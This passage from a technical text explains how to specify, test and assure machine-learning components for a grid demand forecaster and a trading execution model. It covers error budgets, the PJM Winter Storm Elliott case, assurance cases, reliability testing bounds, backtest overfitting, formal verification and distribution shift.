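A fault tree starts with one harm at the top and works down through its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough, the engineer joins them with an OR and, if they are rare, adds their rates. If two causes must coincide, the engineer joins them with an AND and multiplies the rate of one by the probability of the other, which is correct only if the two are independent. In the grid operator's tree, "customers disconnected" sits above an OR. One branch is a large forecast error AND too little reserve, and others cover broken power stations and failed transmission lines. A fault tree contains only the causes that somebody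 thought of, so it makes sense to do the hazard analysis first.

### An error budget for the forecaster

Suppose the grid operator tolerates one shortage in ten years from forecast errors, with a separate allowance for the other branches. Suppose also that reserves fail to cover one large forecast error in ten. A large error here means that demand exceeds the forecast by more than 2 gigawatts at some point in the day. (All these numbers are assumed.) Then:

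shortages per year = large errors per year × share of large errors that reserves fail to cover

The tolerated rate is 0.1 shortages a year, and one in ten large errors causes a shortage despite the reserves, so the model may make about one large error a year. Without the reserves, it could make only one every ten years. The reserves provide most of the protection, so the model's requirement depends on an accurate estimate of how often they fail to prevent a shortage.

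That figure is easy to get wrong. The operator may have found that, across all the days in its records, reserves were too thin to absorb a large error on one day in ten. Using that number in the formula assumes that large errors are no more likely on those days than on others. But extreme weather can spoil the forecast and shut down power stations at the same time, which makes large errors more likely when reserves are thin and quickly shrinks the budget.

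| Share of large errors that fall on days with thin reserves | Large errors the model may make | Shortages if it still makes one large error a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (independent) | One a year | One in 10 years |
| 3 in 10 | One in 3 years | About one in 3 years |
| 5 in 10 | One in 5 years | One in 2 years |
| All | One in 10 years | One a year |

Something like this happened in December 2022 at PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States. *Winter Storm Elliott* (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023) reports a forecast peak of 126,968 megawatts for 23 December and an expected reserve of almost 29,000. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says the forecast was about 8 percent too low, which is roughly 10,000 megawatts. Unplanned outages at power stations also grew that day, from about 12,000 megawatts to 34,500. The reserve could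 have absorbed the forecast error alone, and might have absorbed the extra outages alone. On a rough sum that ignores exports to neighbouring grids, the two together exceeded the reserve.

Another barrier, some customers' agreements to cut their consumption on request, also performed badly. The firms managing these schemes had told PJM to expect cuts of 4,336 megawatts that day and 7,400 the next. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the actual cuts were 1,100 and 2,400 megawatts. PJM says its system operated reliably through the storm, but it had to use emergency procedures and ask the public to save electricity.

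PJM says that the low forecast did not make the generators perform poorly. That is surely right, but the independence assumption still fails, because the same cold caused much of both problems. There was also a small direct link between them, because a low forecast can leave power stations that need a day's notice unscheduled, and PJM had about 3,000 megawatts of these.

So the grid operator should check what its reserves were on the days when the forecast was badly wrong. Ten years of records may contain only ten such days, too few for a precise estimate, so it is safer to base the budget on a pessimistic estimate. If the operator cannot rule out that half of all large errors occur when reserves are thin, the model's limit is one large error in five years. Working out how much testing is needed to show that a model meets such a limit is a separate, hard problem.

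### Why average accuracy is the wrong requirement

Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gives PJM's average hourly forecast error for that same December as 2.08 percent. The report also counts 185 "shortage cases" in the month, in which reserves were below the required level, and 183 of them fell on 23 and 24 December. The low average error obscures those two days because it combines them with 29 others, and an annual average would obscure them even more. If the error rose from 2 to 10 percent for ten hours, the annual average would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

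Training makes this worse because, as the National Academies committee explains, learning algorithms usually minimise the average error over all the training data, accepting worse results on rare cases in return for better ones on common cases. A forecasting model can therefore improve on average while getting worse on hot public holidays. The committee recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring much lower error rates where mistakes do more harm.

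An average of absolute errors also ignores their direction. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that reads speed limit signs, for which mistaking 40 mph for 30 is far less dangerous than mistaking it for 70. For the grid operator, a forecast that is 3 gigawatts too high wastes money, but one that is too low by the same amount may leave people without power.

Average accuracy still deserves a line in the requirements, because a model that always predicts a record peak would hardly ever forecast too little and would be useless. But the requirements that protect anyone are limits on particular kinds of bad behaviour. With assumed numbers, they might look like this:

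| Requirement | Demand forecaster | Order-execution model |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors | Demand exceeds the forecast by more than 2 gigawatts on at most one day a year | At most one client order in 1,000 costs over 1 percent more than the market's average price in the same period |
| Response time | Forecast ready by 10:00; after that the control room uses the fallback | Decision within 50 milliseconds; the system discards later ones |
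| Outside the operating range | System raises an alert and supplies the fallback forecast | System sends no new orders and hands over to a trader |
| Time to detect and stop | Control room notices a growing shortfall within 30 minutes and replaces the forecast within another hour | System stops all orders within 5 seconds of the first harmful one |

The forecaster's first limit comes from the error budget and assumes that large errors and thin reserves occur independently. If they tend to occur together, the limit would have to be stricter. The broker's 5-second limit comes from a similar calculation. Suppose the broker will accept a loss of at most €200,000 from one incident, order limits cap the model's trades at €1 million a second, and a malfunctioning model overpays by 1 percent. Losses then build up at €10,000 a second, which leaves 20 seconds to notice the problem and stop. In a turbulent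 market the model might overpay by 4 percent, which would leave only 5 seconds. A person watching a screen cannot reliably react that fast, so the stop must be automatic.

### Writing down the operating range

These limits apply only within the operating range, so somebody has to specify that range in terms that a program or a control-room engineer can check. The entries below are also assumed.

| System | Condition | Range in which the model may be used |
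|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Temperature | −12 to 34 °C throughout the region |
| Forecaster | Change in temperature | Less than 12 °C in 12 hours |
| Forecaster | Type of day | Any, except public holidays above 28 °C |
| Forecaster | Input data | Weather forecast under 6 hours old; readings from at least 95 percent of substations |
| Execution model | Shares | A named list, each with a year or more of trading records |
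| Execution model | Order size | At most 5 percent of the share's average daily trading |
| Execution model | State of the market | Continuous trading; price swings no larger than in the test data |
| Execution model | Input data | Prices under 100 milliseconds old |

Each limit should correspond to data that the developers have. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to state how complete the data must be along each measurable dimension of the operating conditions. For the forecaster, this can be as simple as counting the recorded days for each combination of temperature band and type of day. A combination with no recorded days is outside the range until data for it are collected.

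Such requirements usually go wrong by missing combinations of conditions. PJM says that the weather of December 2022 was within the outer limits of what it had planned for that winter, yet its model "had never seen the conditions", because a sudden plunge in temperature coincided with a holiday and a weekend. PJM says only that an algorithm produces the forecast, so the model may or may not have been a learned one. A limit on temperature alone might well have failed to flag that day. A limit on the rate of change would have flagged it, if someone had thought to include one, because the temperature fell 29 degrees Fahrenheit (16 °C) in 12 hours, beating the previous record of 22 (12 °C).

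That is difficult but feasible for the grid operator, because electricity demand depends on a fairly short list of things, most of which change slowly or appear in a weather forecast. The broker has no such list, because the conditions that matter to an execution model include what other traders are doing and why, which the broker cannot see. A rival may introduce an algorithm that detects the model's buying pattern and trades ahead of it, while price swings, order sizes and everything else in the table look normal. The National Academies committee calls such settings open worlds, where a system will encounter new things even inside its stated range.

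The broker can therefore only define the range using measurable stand-ins for the real conditions. The broker also needs a rule based on results. If the model's trades cost clearly more than expected and nobody can explain why, the broker treats the market as outside the range. The broker will already have lost some money by then, which is another reason to detect problems and stop the model quickly.

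Even a well-chosen range needs a reliable way to check whether conditions are inside it. The committee warns that a learned component making this check can misjudge them. The forecaster's temperature limits have a similar problem, because checking them depends on someone else's weather forecast for tomorrow.

### The assurance case

The grid operator now has a list of hazards, a budget, some limits and a range, and people will ask why these should convince anyone. The operator can answer with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

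AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed, builds such a case for a learned component in six stages. The developers:

1. define which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet;
2. translate these into requirements that somebody can measure on the model;
3. specify and collect the data, and keep a separate set for verification;
4. train the model and record the choices made;
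5. verify the model against its requirements;
6. integrate it into the system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the argument, using a template from AMLAS. If a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. In the first stage, they write the requirement without reference to machine learning, and they may make it less demanding where a conventional component or a person backs up the model. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so developers must get the tolerable level of risk from elsewhere. It also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use, which suits the forecaster. An execution model that learned by trial and error would fit less well, though Hawkins and colleagues think the stages on requirements and data could still help.

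A short version of the forecaster's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows how a forecast can contribute to a shortage | Hazard analysis by modellers and control-room staff; past incidents | An incident that is not on the list |
| One large error a year is tolerable | Error budget; reserve levels on days with large errors | Large errors that cluster on days with thin reserves |
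| The data cover the operating range | Number of days for each combination of weather and type of day | Empty or nearly empty combinations |
| The model stays within its limits | Results on verification data that the modellers never saw | Verification days that all come from mild years |
| Staff switch to the fallback in time | Timed drills | Alerts that staff have learned to ignore |

### Can such a case argue for anything?

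The third column addresses an old objection to assurance cases, which is that the people who write them usually want the system approved and so look for evidence in its favour. The standard example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, which called the safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

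Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, set out her arguments in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and repeated them in a mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). She says that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect, and blames confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. She adds that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and that the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation, follow prescriptive rules instead. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the safety-case tradition, reject some of the common criticisms but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

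The usual reply is to have people who did not build the case look for flaws in it. Leveson answers that reviewers suffer from the same bias. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) considers competent outside reviewers a good defence, but notes that they typically review only occasionally and mostly near the end. Hawkins therefore wants developers to look for challenges to the case at every step, as well as having it independently reviewed. In his insulin pump example, this reveals that the original list of hazards omitted allergic reactions to the pump's materials.

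Asking authors to doubt their own work is useful but provides little independent scrutiny. It is better to have reviewers produce something themselves. *Assurance 2.0* describes a "countercase", an argument that the system is *not* fit for use, and the National Academies committee wants the verification team to draw up its own data requirements. A reviewer who has to assemble the ten days on which the forecaster is most likely to fail will learn more than one who looks for gaps in a finished argument.

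Leveson also points out that nobody has shown safety cases to work better than prescriptive rules. Where precedent supports a fixed rule, such as a limit on order size, the broker should follow it. But she bases her preference for prescriptive rules on historical precedent, and there is little of that yet for learned components. For the parts that no established rule covers, the realistic alternative to an assurance case is often no written argument at all.

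### Which role should the model have?

The procedure can also end with the conclusion that the model should not do the job. There are three possible roles, and there is a good argument for each.

The operator can let the model advise and leave the decision to a person. That person may know that today's conditions are new to the model, even if its output doesn't show it. PJM's staff knew before the storm that the forecast was very uncertain, and deliberately scheduled far more capacity than it called for. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that the first usable guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency was also for applications that assist a human. The case for an advisory role fails once people stop questioning the advice or have no time to.

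Alternatively, the model can act on its own within independent protection, such as order limits or reserves that do not depend on the forecast. As in the error-budget argument, the model then has to meet only a modest target. The protection can be simple conventional software or equipment that engineers know how to specify and test, but it must be truly independent of the model and cover the harm in question. For example, a limit on order size does not stop a model from paying slightly too much on every order for a month.

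Finally, the operator can rely on the model to perform the safety function. The best argument for doing so is that no conventional method performs some functions well enough, so refusing the model means going without protection. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image is one such function, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a learned component that does this in an emergency-braking system. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, so relying on a model takes considerable work. Even this example is favourable, because a driver can normally still brake. The National Academies committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

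It is fairly clear that the broker's model should act inside independent protection, because orders go out too fast for a person to approve each one and buying shares doesn't require a learned component to be the final safeguard. The grid operator should plan for the same role, since its forecaster may be called advisory but determine actions in practice.

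## Testing before deployment and what it can prove

A grid operator with adequate reserves can tolerate about one large error a year from its forecaster. To show that a model meets even this modest limit, the operator needs roughly three years of test days without a large error.

If a model fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so statisticians set the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability at the value of p for which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, gives exact bounds of 13.9 percent after 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent after 50.

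| Claim to support | Clean testing needed | Time in real use |
|---|---|---|
| At most one large forecast error a year | 1,100 days | 3 years |
| At most one large forecast error in five years | 5,500 days | 15 years |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 daily forecasts | 30,000 days | 82 years |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (the minimum for SIL 1) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours (the minimum for SIL 3) | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |

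A model must be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. A forecaster that averages one large error a year has only a 5 percent chance of getting through three years without one, but even a forecaster that averages one every ten years would fail about a quarter of the time. If one large error occurs, the operator needs about 4.7 years of testing in total instead of three, and after two errors it needs 6.3.

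### An old result about software

A test run without failures is limited evidence of reliability for any software, not only machine learning. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, if a tester has no prior knowledge of a program, there is an even chance that it will next fail within a further period as long as the failure-free run. A forecasting system that ran for three years without a large error would have an even chance of making one in the next three. To claim higher reliability, the tester has to start with strong beliefs about the program, and those beliefs need evidence of their own.

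In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of such a system would take over a million years, on average, to fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

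They did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them much faster than they arrive. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. The demand forecaster is such a system, and a computer could run it on 30,000 past days in under an hour. But the operator would need 82 years of records, and those from the 1940s wouldn't show how well it forecasts demand in a region where air conditioning is common. The number of relevant days with known outcomes limits the test, however fast the computer is.

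According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges that demonstrating such high reliability this way is very difficult.

Testing can support stronger claims if the assessment allows for the possibility that the software has no faults. In the calculations in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), confidence in future failure-free operation can then approach certainty as failure-free runs accumulate. A single failure rules out the possibility that the software is fault-free. The argument may suit a small shutdown program, but it doesn't help with a demand forecaster, which everyone expects to be wrong sometimes.

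### Trials that are not independent

The broker's requirement seems much easier to test. It was that at most one client order in 1,000 should cost over 1 percent more than the market's average price. Testing this takes 3,000 orders with none over that limit. At an assumed 200 orders a day, this would take 15 trading days.

However, all 3,000 orders went through the same market in the same three weeks. If the model handles every order well in a calm market and many badly in a turbulent one, the broker has effectively made 15 observations, one for each trading day, or perhaps only one, of a single calm period. With 15 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 18 percent of days, which is far weaker than a bound of one order in 1,000.

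In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs tend to change gradually, so once they enter a region the software handles badly, they may stay there for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Salako and Zhao add to their model a separate probability that one failure follows another, and then work out the least confidence the evidence can justify.

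Surprisingly, they found that in some scenarios a test with no failures justifies less confidence than a test with a few. A perfect record may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that successes come in long runs and the testers have seen only one of them. A few isolated failures among many successes are evidence against such runs. Even so, each additional failure adds a lot to the testing required.

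The 3/n bound also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A clean record from mild winters, however long, is weak evidence of how a system will perform in a severe one. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about conventional software, whose measured reliability applies only to a particular environment. A learned component's environment may change after the test ends. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recognises arguments from a good record in use, but does not prescribe how to construct them for machine-learning components whose performance depends on context and evolves.

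Testers also have to decide when to stop. Someone who checks the results every evening and stops at the first good one will stop too early more often than the stated 5 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often the tester checks. The bound is on a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next trial reveals a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

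The idea goes back to a 1953 estimate for unseen animal species, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. Suppose 1,000 test days reveal eight different causes of forecast errors above 1 gigawatt, and five of those causes appear only once. The estimated chance that another day reveals a new cause is then 5 in 1,000, or about two new causes a year. This number is useful to the grid operator, who can fix known causes or exclude them from the operating range. However, the basic guarantee again requires independent trials from the conditions of use. Li and colleagues extend it to tests drawn from different conditions, but only where the difference is known.

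### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a large and representative test may not show which rule a model has learned. Suppose two models that forecast electricity demand both have an average error of 2 percent on last year's data. One has learned that demand rises with temperature, and the other that it rises in July and August. In an ordinary year their forecasts are nearly the same, because July and August are the hot months. But in a heatwave in early October, the second model's forecast may be 3 gigawatts too low.

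D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score do not fully determine the model, so training may produce any of many models that score equally well. They repeated the same training procedure while varying details that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters. The resulting models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data but behaved differently on stress tests, such as distorted images for an image classifier.

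Those experiments are six years old and did not include demand forecasters, so the grid operator can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be. The operator can easily measure it, though, by training the forecaster 20 times with different seeds and comparing the 20 forecasts for a hot October day. If they range from 29 to 33 gigawatts, the training data do not determine the forecast, and a good test score is little evidence that the model the team kept will be accurate on such days. Close agreement is less informative, since all 20 models learned from the same records and may share the same mistake.

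The National Academies committee describes a classifier that made such a mistake, telling bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. The committee recommends altering inputs that should be irrelevant and checking that the output stays the same. For the forecaster, a tester could change the month in the input while keeping the temperature, the day of the week and the hours of daylight. A large change in the forecast would expose the second model before October.

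### Backtests and lucky strategies

Traders have a related problem, because they usually test many models on the same past market data, which is called backtesting, and keep the best. If they test enough worthless models, some will look excellent by luck. Choosing a model based on such results is called backtest overfitting.

The usual score in a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy that earns 6 percent a year above that rate, with a standard deviation of 12 percent, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Many investors would be pleased with a ratio above 1.

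If a firm tests a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio is zero on five years of data, the measured ratio will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. Among 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A firm that tests 1,000 independent worthless strategies should therefore expect the best one to have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 3.24 × 0.45, or 1.45, although any single one of them would be very unlikely to reach that level.

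| Worthless strategies tried on five years of data | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for this. It compares the measured ratio with the best one expected from luck, instead of with zero, and expresses the result as a confidence level. It also accounts for the length of the record and for unusually frequent extreme losses. Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has a ratio of 1.8 over five years. That is four standard deviations above zero, but only 0.78 of a standard deviation above 1.45, the best ratio expected from luck, which corresponds to a confidence of about 78 percent. The strategy would need a ratio of about 2.2 to reach 95 percent.

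The correction depends on an accurate count of the strategies tried. Researchers may remember the 50 they wrote up and forget the 950 that a program tried overnight. Many strategies will also be minor variations on each other, so 1,000 may amount to only 100 independent ones, and estimating that number takes judgement. Holding back the most recent year of data until the end is a good safeguard, but it works properly only once. If the chosen strategy fails on that year and the team goes back to try another, the result has influenced the search, and that year's data is no longer a fully independent test.

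The same selection effect applies to trading costs, which are a more natural score than the Sharpe ratio for the broker's execution model because the model does not choose investments. Suppose the cost of an order varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, and the broker compares 1,000 equally good settings of the model on 2,500 past orders. If the results are independent, the best setting will seem to save about 0.03 percent per order by luck alone, and a real improvement might well be smaller than that.

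### Prices that do not react

Another defect in backtesting an execution model, which more data cannot fix, is that the recorded prices don't reflect the effect of the model's own orders. Suppose the record shows 2,000 shares on offer at €10.00. The model buys them in the backtest, but a second later the record still shows 2,000 shares at that price, because nobody bought them in reality. The model can keep buying at €10.00 all afternoon. In a real market, sellers would notice the demand and raise their prices.

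A backtest that omits an order's effect on the price can leave out a large cost. One rule of thumb estimates this effect by multiplying the stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a volatility of 2 percent and an order of 5 percent of daily volume, the largest in the broker's assumed operating range, the estimate is about 0.45 percent, nearly half of the 1 percent in the broker's requirement.

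The error also favours models that trade too quickly. The backtest leaves out the extra cost of buying everything at once, so a model that does this can beat one that spreads out its purchases and would be cheaper in practice. Brokers can add an estimated price reaction to the backtest, but the result then depends on the estimate.

### Proofs about every input in a range

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample. In electricity, researchers have applied it mainly to neural networks used in place of grid calculations. For example, grid operators solve optimal power flow problems to find the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand without overloading any line. Solving many of these problems is slow, but a neural network trained on solved cases can approximate an answer almost instantly. Unlike a demand forecast,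 that answer can be checked immediately against known equations.

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) sets out the usual form of such a proof. Engineers choose a central input, such as the expected demand at every substation, and a distance around it. They find the worst output the network could give for any input within that distance and compare it with a limit. If a power line can carry 500 megawatts and the worst case is 480 (assumed figures), the output is proven to stay below the limit for every combination of demands within that distance, including untested ones.

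Finding the exact worst case is hard. Many networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged if it is positive. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and its worst case is easy to find. The exact method therefore treats each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and searches the combinations. Fifty undecided units have about a quadrillion combinations. Good solvers can skip most of them, but *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) concludes that the exact method scales too poorly to use during training or to handle the complex nonlinear behaviour of realistic power systems.

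Faster methods calculate a limit that the worst case cannot exceed. Interval bound propagation, for instance, starts from the possible range of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose two units both output the region's demand, which lies between 30 and 33 gigawatts, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges as unrelated and gives a range of −3 to 3. Because the calculated range can be wider than the true one, the method may fail to prove something that is true.

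Both 2025 papers use bounds of this general kind. *Fast and Certified Bounding* applies the interval method to the power-flow problem itself, in a simplified version that must also allow for equipment failures. The method bounds the best solution and identifies cases that have no solution. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* builds worst-case guarantees into training, so that the network learns to reduce its largest violations as well as its average error. The final certificate may show that no violation is possible within the input range, or only that violations cannot exceed a certain size.

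How much an operator should demand of these proofs is open to dispute. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites research on networks that choose the output of power stations. Their schedules can cost less than 1 percent more than the best solution on average, but in the worst case the excess can be orders of magnitude larger. The paper considers verification a poor way to decide whether to adopt a network, because it requires heavy computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. It proposes certifying each schedule instead. A second calculation gives a cost that no valid schedule can go below, so the operator knows the most it could be overpaying.

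That seems sensible for costs, since an expensive schedule that almost never occurs does little harm. It is less convincing for overloaded lines, where one rare case can start a blackout, so the operator needs to know the worst case.

The size of neural networks remains the main obstacle to proving them robust. According to the National Academies committee, existing methods prove robustness only against certain kinds of input change and do not scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing. A proof also applies to a mathematical description of the grid, not the grid itself, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about proofs in general. For example, the simplified "DC" power-flow equations treat voltages as constant, so a proof that uses them can't rule out voltage problems.

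For the demand forecaster, the operator might prove that the output always lies between 15 and 45 gigawatts, or that a one-degree change in a temperature reading never moves the output by more than 1 gigawatt. Both proofs help protect against absurd outputs, but neither shows that the forecast is right.

### Putting the tests in order

Since no single test is enough, it makes sense to run the inexpensive and harmless ones first and to give the model authority gradually. CISA recommends a similar order for operational technology. Operators start on test equipment, where rough tests allow quick changes, then move to realistic systems that include actual hardware, and continue testing in production only after that.

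| Stage | Execution model | Demand forecaster | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past orders and prices | Past days | Only past conditions; prices do not react |
| Simulation | Artificial market that responds to orders | Artificial weather and demand | The simulator may be wrong |
| Stress scenarios | Price crashes, late data, very high message volumes | Hot holidays, sudden cold, missing readings | Only what somebody imagined |
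| Parallel running | Live prices, but orders go nowhere | Live forecasts that the control room ignores | Few rare events; no real trades |
| Limited release | A small share of real orders | Mild days only | Little evidence about large orders or extreme weather |

The most common mistake in a replay is to give the model information it would not have had at the time. A forecasting model tested with the temperatures later recorded will look more accurate than it is, because in use it receives only a weather forecast. The operator therefore needs an archive of old weather forecasts as well as old weather. It should also test the model only on days after all of its training data.

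Simulation can supply the missing reactions and the missing days. For models that price and hedge options, Cohen and colleagues describe generating artificial market histories, but they stress that the generator is itself a statistical model. If it was fitted to calm years, it may produce a thousand more calm years, which add to the number of trials without adding much evidence. A model that learns by trial and error inside a simulator may also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The broker should at least repeat the tests with price reactions half and twice as strong as its best estimate. (Simulations in which many trading programs react to each other are a subject of their own.)

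Stress scenarios cover conditions that are rare or absent in the records. The broker might use price movements like those of the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which led ESMA and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls. The grid operator could take a record of a hot working day and change it to a public holiday. Nobody knows the true demand for this invented day, but staff can check whether the forecast is plausible and whether the system detects that it is outside its operating range.

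A system that passes a test in severe conditions may still fail in milder ones. A forecasting model, for example, may cope with 38 °C on a working day and fail at 31 °C on a holiday. An engineer can trust a bridge with a 20-tonne lorry after it has carried 40 tonnes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software generally lacks this kind of continuity. They regard stress testing more as a way to find faults than as a way to measure dependability.

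Article 10 of RTS 6 requires the broker, as an investment firm, to test that its trading systems can handle high volumes of messages and trades. ESMA explains that the benchmark is twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If the broker's peak was 5,000 messages a second (an assumed figure), the system must handle 10,000. The broker can use the same test to check that the model still meets its 50-millisecond limit for decisions. ESMA acknowledges that the full cycle, from generating an order to processing the completed trade, is harder to test, and asks for a reasonable level of assurance there.

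Running a system at twice the peak message volume of the previous six months tests whether it can handle the load, not whether its trading decisions are correct. A system that processes 10,000 messages a second but buys the wrong quantity every time would pass. The simplest way to run the test is to replay an ordinary busy day at double speed, which doesn't expose the model to unfamiliar prices. If the six months were quiet, the benchmark will also be low, and a crisis might bring three times their peak volume.

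Parallel running, in which the new model receives live data but its outputs have no effect, suits the forecaster well. Demand does not depend on a forecast that nobody uses, so each day gives a fair comparison between the new model, the old method and the outcome. A year of this covers every season, though by the 3/n rule a year without large errors only shows that they happen less than about three times a year. For the broker, parallel running reveals late decisions, missing data and absurd order sizes. It can't show what the orders would have cost, because they never reach the market.

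The broker can find that out only by trading. In a limited release, it might assign one small client order in twenty at random to the new model and compare its trading costs with the old model's. Random assignment prevents the new model from getting all the easy orders. Small differences still take a long time to detect. If costs have a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, the broker needs about 9,800 orders in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a saving of 0.02 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Small orders also barely move prices, so good results with them don't justify giving the new model the largest ones. The broker should raise the size limit in steps and check the costs again at each one.

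The grid operator can't randomly assign customers to different forecasts, since they all share one grid. It could start by using the new model only on mild spring days when its forecast is within 1 gigawatt of the old method's. A mistake would do the least harm on those days, but the operator would also learn the least about how the model performs in a heatwave. Before the first summer, the operator should therefore decide in writing how many hot days the model must forecast alongside the old method, and how accurately, before the control room relies on it in hot weather.

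## How changing data make a model wrong

A model that has passed all of these tests can still become less accurate as people buy electric cars, factories close and rival traders install new software. CISA calls this model drift and warns that changes to an industrial process can affect a model's performance.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as tomorrow's temperature and the day of the week, and y for the outcome, such as demand. p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each outcome occurs, and p(y | x) how likely each outcome is for a given input. The training records come from the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). Distribution shift means that this distribution is different when the model is in use. Statisticians name the main cases after the part that changes.

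| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Grid example | Market example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, p(x) | The outcome for a given input | More days above 35 °C, on which people use as much electricity as they always did in such heat | Clients send larger orders, but an order of a given size moves the price as before |
| Label shift | How often each outcome occurs, p(y) | The inputs that go with a given outcome | Ageing transformers fail more often, with the same warning signs | Sudden price jumps become more common, with the same pattern of orders before them |
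| Concept shift | The outcome for a given input, p(y given x) | Perhaps the inputs | Offices close, so a mild Tuesday needs less electricity | Other traders react faster, so the same order costs more |

Covariate shift can harm a model only if the model gives wrong answers for some inputs. Models tend to be least accurate on inputs that were rare in their training data, so their average error rises when those inputs become common. For example, suppose a forecasting model errs by 1 percent on ordinary days and 6 percent on very hot ones. If the share of very hot days rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the model's average error rises from 1.05 to 1.5 percent.

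Label shift changes how likely an alarm is to be genuine. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 percent of transformers that are about to fail and for 5 percent of healthy ones. If 1 percent are about to fail, the share of alarms that are genuine is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or 15 percent. If ageing raises the failure rate to 4 percent, the share rises to 43 percent, even though the alarm still detects the same proportion of failing transformers and goes off for the same proportion of healthy ones. Staff who still expect only 15 percent of alarms to be genuine will dismiss too many.

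Concept shift is the hardest kind of change to notice because the inputs may look normal. Statistical detectors that use only the inputs cannot reveal it, so somebody has to compare predictions with outcomes.

The remedies differ too. For label shift, recalculating the probabilities with the new failure rate may be enough. For covariate shift, the operator can give the old records of hot days more weight. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, point out that such reweighting requires that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and that the operator can accurately estimate how much more common each input has become. After a concept shift, some of the old records no longer reflect the current relation between inputs and outcomes, and only new outcomes can correct the model.

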